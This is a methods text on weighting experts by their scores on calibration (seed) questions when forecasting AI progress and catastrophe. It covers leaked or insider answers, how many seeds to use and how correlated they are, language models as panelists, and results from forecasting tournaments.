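The order of the questions also matters. Some analysts ask the seeds first and tell experts how they did before asking the targets. Others mix seeds and targets at random. Experts will then recognise some of the retrospective seeds but may not notice the prospective ones. Feedback is useful but reveals the answers, so if experts answer on different days, the analyst should withhold feedback until the last expert has finished and ask everyone not to discuss the questions before then.

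### Signs that someone looked up an answer

The clearest sign of looked-up answers or inside knowledge is a series of medians that match the true values too precisely. Suppose an expert estimates a percentage, giving a median of 50 and lower and upper percentiles of 40 and 60. Those figures imply a chance of about 1 in 220 that the true value equals the median to one decimal place. One such match in ten seed questions could be luck, but if the questions are independent and the ranges are similar, the chance of four or more is less than 1 in 10 million. Matches on round numbers are much weaker evidence, since experts and companies both tend to use figures such as $200 billion.

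An expert whose 90% ranges are 2 points wide for published benchmark scores but 30 points wide for similar scores due next month probably knew the published ones. Repeating a published mistake also suggests that an expert had seen the answer. OpenAI's launch page briefly gave a competitor's score as 78% before changing it, so an expert who answers exactly 78% may well have seen that version.

None of these signs distinguishes looking up an answer from remembering it or learning it at work, and some have innocent explanations. Looking only at successes can also mislead. The New York Times raised questions about a trader's winning bets on Senate elections on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined the trader's wider history and found that it suggested other explanations. An analyst should likewise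 check an expert's wrong answers. Someone who gives very narrow ranges on every seed question and is wrong on half of them is more likely to be overconfident than dishonest.

The simplest remedy is to ask experts after each seed whether they already knew the answer. If an expert says yes, the analyst drops that seed for that person and uses a spare one. If the expert says no but the numbers look suspicious, the facilitator can ask how they arrived at them. When doubts remain, the analyst can calculate the weights with and without the suspect answers and publish both sets. An expert who admits to looking up answers should get no score from the retrospective seeds, because nobody can tell which of the other answers were honest.

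The analyst should settle these rules before the session. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to investigate only the experts whose views on the target seem wrong.

### Staff of AI companies

Prospective seeds don't rule out inside knowledge. Most people would have to forecast the answer to "Will OpenAI release a new model before 14 May?", but an OpenAI employee may have seen the launch plan.

People appear to use inside knowledge when they can make money from it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI dismissed someone for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't reveal which bets the employee made. Separately, the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions on OpenAI-related events, held in 60 accounts, as suspected insider trades. Some were bets on the release dates of GPT-5,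 the video model Sora and OpenAI's browser. In the 40 hours before the browser's launch, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. This pattern suggests insider trading but doesn't prove who placed the bets or what they knew.

Prediction markets have some reason to welcome people with inside information. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have courted them on the grounds that their bets are a useful signal. A market is meant to produce an answer, so it benefits when someone who knows the answer takes part. But an analyst already has the answer to a seed question, or soon will, and only wants to know how well the expert judges uncertainty.

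Job titles are a poor guide to who has inside knowledge. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets were about the year's most-searched people, not AI. *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026) quotes Google as saying the engineer used a tool available to all employees. *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. Whatever the court decides, an analyst who bars only a company's researchers from answering a seed question about that company could miss many other people who know the answer.

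### How much insiders know that others don't

The best public evidence on the size of this gap comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, metrics on how it trains its models, forecasts of a future model's metrics and interviews with staff.

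METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its team found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate where redactions mattered, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

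*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of an August report from Anthropic differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

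Suppose an analyst had asked this seed question in October: "How many times faster has Anthropic's index of model capabilities risen since October 2025 than it did before?" METR's main estimate was 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. That argument fails once the internal models are included. An outsider who gave 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 as percentiles would have missed, perhaps despite reasoning well from the available evidence. An employee with access to the internal scores could have worked out the figure.

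Even without insiders, it would have been a bad seed because outsiders can't check which estimate is right. METR's estimate had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Even with access to the data, most of the METR team remained uncertain about how much faster Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. They concluded that the pace had about doubled, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Insiders know many more facts, but they still need to judge uncertainty well, and the analyst can test that with seed questions about which they have no inside knowledge.

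A workable rule is to list, for each seed, the organisations whose people might know the answer, and have everyone from those organisations skip it. That includes contractors, people who left recently and outside evaluators such as METR's staff. Experts shouldn't have to say whether they know the answer, because admitting to knowing a launch date reveals that one has been set. Letting them choose which seeds to skip would be worse, since they could avoid the hard ones.

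Suppose a panel has 20 seeds and includes staff from four AI companies. If the analyst takes three seeds from each company and eight from other sources, such as official statistics, each employee skips the three from their own company and answers 17. The calibration scores then need the same correction for unequal numbers of answers that they need when experts drop out partway through.

On the target question, the analyst should let insiders use what they know, as long as doing so doesn't break a confidentiality agreement. But insiders can't explain their reasons to the rest of the panel. METR acknowledged a similar problem when it said that redactions made readers rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." The analyst can ask all experts whether non-public information affected their target answers, and report the panel's result with and without those who say yes. Whether company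 staff have a conflict of interest is a separate matter.

### Language models as panel members

An analyst may want to include language models on the panel or compare them with its human members. A model may have encountered the answers in its training data, and no facilitator can watch for that. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) calls this foreknowledge bias, in which the forecaster has information from after the supposed date of the forecast. For example, if a set of questions from 2023 asks who will win the 2024 US presidential election, the training data of a model trained in 2025 may already contain the result. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful with each new generation of models.

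Search tools can also leak answers. Restricting a search to pages published before a certain date doesn't reliably prevent this, because websites often change a page after publishing it, as OpenAI did with its launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Alur and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to enforce a cut-off date reliably and built a system to detect violations. They also tested their forecasting system on prediction markets that were still open, so nobody could know the outcomes. The results supported their findings on past questions, which is good evidence that leaks didn't explain the system's performance.

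For retrospective seeds, the analyst can turn off web search and use only facts that postdate the model's training data. The analyst can also check for foreknowledge by separately asking the model to recall the answer, as Lorenz and Fritz did in their trial. But even if the model can't recall a score, its training data may still cover closely related events, such as the reaction to that score. A cautious answer doesn't show that the model lacked the information either. Alur and colleagues report that language models often give a probability of 95% even when the outcome is certain.

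Prospective seeds avoid all this, provided the analyst uses the same version of the model throughout. If the developer replaces it in April, the scores on January's seeds apply to the old version, and the new one may have been trained on some of the answers.

Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all of a study's questions so that others can examine them. This is good practice, but the questions and their answers can then end up in training data and in what future experts read. The analyst should publish them only after the last panelist has answered, and write new ones for the next panel.

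## Choosing the number, difficulty and independence of the questions

An analyst can rarely score every seed question. A source may cancel publication of a figure, or an expert may work for the company the question is about or have already seen the answer. The analyst therefore has to decide how many questions must remain usable for the scores to be meaningful, and draft more than that.

### How many seeds

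Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, regardless of the number of target questions, and many analysts have followed him. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the study of 49 panels described earlier, lists the seeds each panel answered. Twenty-one panels had exactly ten, and only 11 had 15 or more. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. They say they base this advice on experience, not on studies of how quickly experts tire.

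The argument for ten is that experts have limited patience. The argument for 15 or more is that a ten-question test lets many bad experts through. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated the scores of three kinds of expert:

| Expert | Share of true values in the four intervals | Average score on ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 5%, 45%, 45%, 5% | 0.44 |
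| Mildly overconfident | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 0.36 |
| Severely overconfident | 20%, 30%, 30%, 20% | 0.13 |

The severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, still outscores the perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time on ten seed questions and 24% of the time on five. On ten seeds, the severely overconfident expert has a 46% chance of scoring above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The average score of such experts doesn't fall below 0.05 until there are 17 seeds.

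According to Cooke's rules of thumb, about 20 seed questions can separate severe overconfidence from good calibration. Ten are enough if the expert is also badly biased in one direction, with half the true values falling beyond the same end of the expert's ranges. Even 50 can't separate mild overconfidence from perfect calibration.

The formula itself is also least reliable when there are few seeds. The chi-square curve describes the test statistic well only if the analyst can expect a fair number of true values in every interval. With ten seeds, the expected number in each outer interval is 0.5. A perfectly calibrated expert will have no true values in either outer interval about 35% of the time, and the highest possible score is then 0.55. With one true value in each outer interval, the highest possible score is 0.83. The gap between those two scores may therefore only reflect whether two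 true values fell just inside or just outside the expert's ranges. Hanea and Nane found that the curve fitted well with 100 seeds, but no panel would answer that many.

### What happens when analysts add or remove seeds

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, used nearly all the panels then available to test how the number of seeds affects performance weighting. For each panel, they computed weights from every possible subset of the seeds and scored the weighted answer on the remaining ones. A panel with ten seeds allows 1,022 such splits. They found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights however many seeds they used, but suggested that there may be a maximum number beyond which the advantage disappears.

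That maximum may not exist. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) notes that very few panels had many seeds and that minor coding errors came to light after publication. More evidence about the experts shouldn't make the weights worse, but in this kind of test, every seed used to set the weights leaves one fewer for checking them, and a check on two or three seeds can hardly detect any difference.

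In a study of 33 panels with 7 to 17 seeds, Colson and Cooke found a correlation of only 0.01 between the number of seeds and how well performance weights did against equal weights on seeds held back for testing. The correlation was 0.50 for the calibration score of the panel's best expert, so having at least one good expert seems to matter more than having a few extra seeds. Within a panel, though, the weights varied much less from one subset of seeds to another as the share of seeds used to set them rose to about 70%.

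The weights can be unstable even with many seeds. A panel on how radioactive material disperses in the air had eight experts and 23 seeds. With all the seeds, one expert got 77% of the weight and another got 23%. When Cooke left out one seed at a time, the first expert's weight ranged from 40% to 100%, and the second's from 0% to 59%. Leaving out a single seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. The analyst's software also sets a new cut-off each time, so which experts get any weight can change.

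The panel's final answer matters more to readers than the weights behind it. In the Delft bachelor's thesis *Cooke's Classical Model*, de Nooy (2025) removed each seed in turn from the same 49 panels and recalculated the calibration score of the combined answer. With item weights, the score was steadier in panels with at least 17 seeds, but only four panels had that many. With weights that stay the same for every question, there was no clear trend. The number of experts made more difference than the number of seeds.

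Statistical adjustment may partly make up for a lack of seeds. In *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023) measured how much each expert's weight varied between random samples of seven seeds, then pulled the least stable weights towards the average. In most of the 49 panels, the combined answer scored about the same as it did with ordinary weights from the full set. This is encouraging for an analyst who loses three seeds out of ten. But these panels had too few seeds to hold any back for testing, and the researchers estimated the variation by sampling from the full set, which an analyst with only seven seeds couldn't do. Tests on two older panels with enough seeds to hold some back were inconclusive.

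It is reasonable to aim for 16 to 20 seed questions that end up being scored, provided they don't all depend on the same few causes. The analyst should also leave out each seed question in turn and publish the resulting range of answers to the target question.

### Too easy, too predictable or too tricky

A seed does little to separate experts if every expert's range contains the true value, and it can also hide bad calibration. Suppose one expert's ranges contain the true values of all five hard seeds and another's contain only one. If both experts' ranges also contain the true values of five easy seeds, and their hits and misses are split evenly above and below their medians, their calibration scores are 0.55 and 0.10, so both pass a cut-off of 0.05. If five more hard seeds replace the easy ones, and each expert does as well on them as on the first five, the second expert's score falls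 to about 0.000005.

If 12 perfectly calibrated experts make independent errors, all 12 will capture the true value on 28% of seeds, so one such seed is no cause for concern. The analyst should worry if all the experts capture the true value on most seeds.

A seed question that experts can answer by extending a trend line has a similar weakness. Everyone who has seen the last four quarterly figures can draw the same line, so the experts will all be right or all be wrong depending on whether the trend holds. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of who understands the subject.

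Trick questions separate experts for the wrong reason. If a question about a benchmark leaves out an unusual test setup, the answers mostly show who happened to know about the setup. Suppose the answers to ten fair seed questions fall into an expert's four intervals with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Replacing one seed from each middle interval with a trick question whose answer lies far above the expert's range changes the counts to 1, 3, 3 and 3, and the expert's score drops from 0.83 to 0.06. Experts who suspect a trap may also widen every range, and they would then score better because they distrusted the analyst.

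An analyst can create much the same problem by accident. People who draft seeds from the news tend to collect surprises, because ordinary results don't make headlines. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 ordinary questions and misses two. If the analyst keeps only the ten most surprising questions, both misses stay in and the expert's hit rate falls from 90% to 80%. A safer method is to pick the source first, such as a leaderboard or statistical release, and then choose entries from it at random.

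### A pilot test

Hanea and Nane recommend a dry run in which one or two specialists check the wording and estimate how long the questions will take. Two people are too few to show whether a question separates experts, so the analyst needs a larger pilot, with perhaps eight people who know the field but won't sit on the panel.

1. Draft about twice as many seeds as the panel will answer, and keep the answers from whoever will choose among them.
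2. Ask the eight people for percentiles and a sentence of reasoning on each seed. Add a ninth set of answers from a simple trend line, with ranges based on how far such lines missed in the past.
3. For each seed, divide the gap between the highest and lowest median by the average width of the 90% ranges. If the medians run from 48 to 52 and the ranges are 20 points wide, the result is 0.2, and people are probably all using the same rule. If it is 3 or more, they may be reading the question differently.
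4. Look at the answers only after marking the doubtful seeds. Where all eight people missed on the same side, read their reasons. Remove the seed if they misunderstood the question, but keep it if they misjudged the world.
5. Score the trend line on the whole set as if it were a person. If it ranks near the top, replace some of the seeds it answered well.

The thresholds in the third step are only a starting point. Eight people are too few to measure difficulty precisely, since all eight would capture the true value 43% of the time even if they were perfectly calibrated. The pilot is good for finding faulty questions, but removing every seed that people got wrong would make the test easy.

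### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. Questions about AI often break this assumption, because one surprise about the speed of progress can affect the answers to many of them.

The appendix on the classical model defends the independence assumption on the grounds that the user of the forecasts wants it to hold. An expert who saw the first few answers fall outside their ranges might widen the remaining ones, and the user would prefer experts who don't need to learn in this way. That preference is sensible when the questions are about unrelated quantities, but it is unreasonable for AI, because anyone who learned that four benchmark scores had beaten expectations should raise their forecast for the fifth.

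The penalty can be severe. Suppose ten seeds form two unrelated families of five, and all five true values in a family always fall in the same interval of the expert's ranges. A perfectly calibrated expert then scores above the 0.05 pass mark only if one family lands in each of the two middle intervals, which happens about 40% of the time.

Real seeds are less closely tied than that. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and their correction gives a rough effective number of seeds. If $M$ seeds form unrelated families of $m$ seeds each, and the correlation within a family is $\rho$, then

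$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose five seeds are about benchmark scores and five are about AI companies' sales, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family. The effective number of seeds is $10/(1 + 4 \times 0.6)$, or about 2.9. Suppose also that an expert's counts are 0, 1, 5 and 4, so four true values were above the expert's 95th percentile and none was below the 5th. The relative information is 0.734. If the ten seeds are independent, the test statistic is $2 \times 10 \times 0.734 = 14.7$ and the calibration score is about 0.002. If they count as three, the statistic is 4.4 and the score is about 0.22.

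The correction also shrinks the relative differences between experts' scores. On ten independent seeds, an expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 scores 0.83, nearly 400 times as much as the expert above. If the seeds count as three, this expert scores 0.97 and the expert above scores 0.22, so with equal information scores this expert gets only about four times the weight.

This is an approximation. The formula gives the exact variance of a simple average, but the calibration score depends on four shares at once, and the chi-square curve fits even worse with three seeds than with ten. The analyst also doesn't know the correlation, which affects the score. The expert in the example would score about 0.08 if the correlation were 0.3 and about 0.32 if it were 0.8.

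Reducing the count has some precedent. When one assessment has several realisations, the classical model's appendix bases the effective number on the number of assessments. The standard software, Excalibur, also lets the analyst lower the number of seeds in the formula, though Hanea and Nane advise doing so only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds. An analyst who lowers it because seeds are correlated should also publish the weights calculated with the full number.

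It is better to avoid the problem when choosing the questions. The table gives the effective number of questions for several designs, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between questions in the same family. The last column also assumes a correlation of 0.2 between questions from different families.

| Design | Effective number, unrelated families | Effective number, related families |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds in two families of five | 2.9 | 2.3 |
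| 20 seeds in two families of ten | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 seeds in five pairs | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 16 seeds in eight pairs | 10 | 3.6 |

Doubling the number of seed questions in the same two families adds almost no evidence. Spreading the questions across more families helps a lot, but even weak dependence between the families removes most of that gain. Sixteen AI questions may therefore provide much less evidence than the analyst hopes, and the analyst should not treat the resulting scores as precise.

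Telling experts about the shared cause can weaken these links. The table with one missing result, suggested earlier, does this if it includes the same model's other scores, because general surprise about progress then affects the answers less. Questions that compare models can also weaken the links. For example, the year's overall progress affects either model's test score more than it affects how much more often one model cheats than the other.

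The analyst can also make the questions more independent by mixing subjects and periods. A set might include a trial with novices, the effect of a safety method, the number of firms using AI, and the time a regulator took to reach a decision. It can also include results from different years, if the experts don't remember them. Reversing a question's wording doesn't make it independent of the original. "What share of tasks did the model fail?" depends on the same fact as "What share did it complete?", so a result above an expert's range on one question would fall below the equivalent range on the other.

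### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Many AI targets are events that either happen or don't, and testing experts on such events takes far more seed questions than testing them on ranges. Every range question tests the same four percentages, whereas an expert may give one event a 5% chance, another 30% and a third 80%. A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, so the analyst has to collect many forecasts of 5%, see how often those events happen, and do the same for every other probability.

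*Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) discusses a version of the calibration score that sorts forecasts into ten groups, centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A rule of thumb for using the chi-square curve is that each group should have at least four expected events and four expected non-events. The 5% group then needs 80 questions, and the ten groups together need at least 288.

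They also tried a score based on an exact distribution, hoping it would need fewer questions, but it was erratic near the top of its scale. For one participant who had answered 21 questions in a geopolitical tournament, three ways of computing the score gave 0.85, 0.97 and 0.22.

Suppose an expert gives a 5% probability to events that happen 15% of the time. If the analyst has 20 such forecasts and flags the expert when at least four of the events happen, the analyst will detect the error only 35% of the time. To detect it about 80% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of flagging an expert whose forecasts are accurate, the analyst needs about 52 forecasts of 5% and a threshold of six events. Reducing the chance of each kind of mistake to 5% takes about 95 forecasts. If only a fifth of the expert's forecasts are 5%, the analyst needs about 260 questions in total just to detect the error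 80% of the time.

Ranges reveal an error of the same size with far fewer questions. If 15% of true values fall beyond each end of an expert's 90% ranges, instead of 5%, the ranges miss 30% of the time. An analyst who asks 20 seed questions and flags any expert with five or more misses will catch this error 76% of the time and wrongly flag a well-calibrated expert about 4% of the time.

All these figures assume that the events are independent. If each pair among 52 events has a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent events is about 8.5.

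Averaging Brier scores avoids the need for groups, but a poorly calibrated forecaster can still get the better score. In an example from Cooke, it never rains when the better-scoring expert forecasts a 45% chance or less, and it always rains when that expert forecasts 55% or more. With the example's 1,000 forecasts, a user could easily learn to read this expert's 55% as certain rain. An analyst with 20 seeds can't make that correction, and for a rare catastrophe it matters a great deal whether events the expert gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time.

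The need for many questions is another reason to turn events into frequencies where possible. Instead of asking whether a particular company will report a breach by an AI agent, researchers can ask how many of 200 named companies will.

A short list of yes-or-no seed questions can still expose very large errors. An expert might give each of ten unrelated events a 5% chance and then see four of them happen. If the 5% figures were right, the chance of four or more happening would be about 1 in 1,000.

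## Testing whether near-term accuracy says anything about unprecedented AI

An analyst can assemble a large, varied set of seeds and still give the wrong experts the most weight on AI catastrophe, because every seed is about something that has already happened or soon will. Performance weighting on such a target relies on an argument that few studies write out:

1. Seed scores mostly reflect skill, and the skill lasts.
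2. The same skill produces good forecasts over decades as well as over months.
3. It works on AI systems unlike any that people have observed.
4. It works on events so rare that none has happened yet.
5. The causes that decided the seeds will also decide the target.

If all five premises are true, an expert who does better on the seed questions will probably be closer to the truth on the target question. The evidence that skill lasts is fairly good within one subject and mixed across subjects. The other premises are harder to check, because a proper test needs outcomes from the distant future or from disasters.

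### What short-run questions leave untested

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that superforecasters earned their record on short-term forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 depend mostly on things that don't exist yet, while forecasts for next year depend largely on things that do, such as the models companies are training and the data centres they are building.

Long-run answers are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the full automation of labour only by 2116. Framing the same question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. An expert may therefore have no settled long-run view whose accuracy a seed score could help predict.

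Lohn illustrates the difficulty of forecasting systems unlike any observed with a die that has only three of its six sides visible. One has a star and two are blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the visible sides guarantee only 1/6, and the hidden ones could raise it to 4/6. The roll is random, but more of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the hidden sides, and Lohn argues that the same is true of AI catastrophe. Most seeds test experts on the visible sides. A seed about a model that nobody outside the company has used comes closer to testing them on the hidden sides, because its answer reveals one, but a catastrophe may depend on a side that no seed has revealed.

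Forecasts of rare events are hard to elicit and to check. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the risk is the same every year, these forecasts imply a 98% and a 99.99% chance, respectively, of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe. Reaching 2030 without one would therefore give an analyst almost no evidence about which group was right.

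A ranking of experts can reverse when the causes of change are different. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of change on each of 38 questions, and another gives 20% every time. If two of the changes happen, the first forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.05 against 0.07. If ten happen, the second does, with 0.20 against 0.24. Neither has shown insight into any particular question, and which one scores better depends only on how many changes happen in the period.

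### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides the most direct test of the argument. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

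The two groups disagreed most about the worst outcomes. According to Karger, the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their estimates were 20% and 9%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came true:

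| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

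Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, the four results together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If all four reflect a single surprise about the speed of progress, the factor is only about three, which seems closer to the truth.

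Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their errors were smaller on AI and larger on climate technology.

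Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

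The success of these rules weakens the case for using such questions as seeds, especially when the target question is whether an unprecedented event will happen.

The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

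### What the missing correlation can show

Weighting the tournament's participants by their accuracy on these questions would therefore not have consistently raised or lowered the estimates of risk. On the second ice-sheet panel, by contrast, dropping the experts who failed the seed questions removed many of the more alarmed ones.

It is much weaker evidence about AI panels in general. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the scores mostly measure accuracy on other subjects. If only the four AI results in the table had set the weights, the domain experts would have gained influence relative to the superforecasters.

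The participants were also a select group, since everyone had either a record of accurate forecasting or expertise in a relevant field. The public scored much lower, so much of the range of skill was missing. Like the short tests of forecasting skill, this narrow range makes a real relationship between skill and estimates of risk hard to detect. If the correlation were 0.3 in a population whose skill is twice as spread out, it would be about 0.16 among the participants, and 0.11 if half of the variation in their scores is luck. With 169 people, a correlation of 0.11 would be statistically significant only about three times in ten.

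An even more basic limitation is that the correlation shows whether forecasters' near-term accuracy is related to what they believe about a risk, but not whether those beliefs are close to the truth. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 3%. Three forecasters who were accurate on near-term questions say 2%, 3% and 4%, while three who were inaccurate say 0.1%, 3% and 30%. Both groups have a median of 3%, so comparing the medians would suggest that accuracy makes no difference, even though the accurate group's estimates are much closer to 3% overall.

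An analyst could look for a link between near-term accuracy and good judgment about unprecedented AI by checking whether accurate people agree more with one another. In the biology follow-up described earlier, they still disagreed widely. Agreement would have been encouraging but not proof, because accurate people can share a mistake.

A strong correlation would also have needed careful interpretation. People who habitually expect no change forecast slow-moving quantities well, and they presumably also tend to think extinction is unlikely. If the accurate participants had been less worried, this habit might have been the reason, rather than any special insight into AI.

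The tournament, the largest test so far, provided no evidence that experts' accuracy on seed questions predicts their accuracy about unprecedented AI. This doesn't refute the argument, but its supporters want to weight experts unequally, so the burden of proof is on them.

### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

Even if skill carries over, seed scores can settle a disagreement only if the people who disagree answer the seed questions differently. Two surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggest they may not.

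*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) is based on surveys in which the company asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll the same month. Both groups judged when AI would be able to match a skilled professional on eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

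The groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different views of 2030:

| Expectation for 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of people's own working time that AI could cover | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work | 5% | Over half |

The last two rows include only adults with jobs. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the public's median answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the staff's implied growth of 17.1%.

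Suppose a panel were divided in the same way. If the seed questions cover what today's models can do, both camps may give similar ranges and get similar scores. The weighted forecast for 2030 will then be close to the equal-weighted one, however carefully the analyst chose the questions.

Seed questions about how AI affects employment might not distinguish the two groups either. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to agree on what capable AI would do to jobs but disagree on how capable it will be.

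An analyst might use a current difference in reported time savings. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Both groups could be right, since they do different jobs. But a seed from a controlled trial, in which both camps predict the time saved on the same task, might separate them better than a seed about a benchmark. Seeds about the rate of change, such as how many points the next model will gain over this one, should also help more than seeds about the current level, such as this model's score, because they are closer to the disagreement.

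These surveys are only suggestive, because the questions had no right answers, respondents gave no percentiles, and the comparison was between a company's staff and the public instead of between experts. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out, so the agreement about the present is among people who had an opinion. But the gap about 2030 is too large for such details to explain. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen only from 39% to 44%.

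### Is weak evidence better than none?

Defenders of seed questions can reply, correctly in principle, that all forecasts about unprecedented AI come from people and that a little evidence about whom to trust is better than none. But such limited evidence justifies only small differences in the weights given to experts.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between experts' accuracy on the seeds and their accuracy on the target. If both are roughly bell-shaped, the chance that the better of two randomly chosen experts on the seeds is also the better one on the target is

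$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If the correlation is 0.5, the expert who does better on the seeds also does better on the target 67% of the time. If it is 0.1, the figure is 53%, barely better than chance. The first worked example gave Expert A nearly all the weight, which makes sense only if the seeds are a good guide to the target. At 53%, that weighting mostly replaces the judgment of two people with the judgment of one.

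Lohn suggests another use for doubts about an expert's reliability. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable multiplies both figures by 0.3, which leaves 6% certainty of a catastrophe, 24% certainty of none, and 70% ignorance. Performance weighting would shift the lost weight to the other experts, whereas this method counts it as ignorance. That seems the more honest choice when every expert's record is on questions far from the target, but someone still has to choose the 30%, and no calibration questions exist that could justify the number.

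Researchers have only partly tested this reply. The earlier tests on held-back seeds support it within a single subject. The tournament is the main test for catastrophic risk, and it can't show that the more accurate participants gave better estimates.

### Splitting the target into parts

An analyst can also make the target questions more like the calibration questions by breaking a catastrophe into the steps that would lead to it. Experts then estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, as well as the chance of the catastrophe itself. Some steps will have good calibration questions even though the catastrophe as a whole has none.

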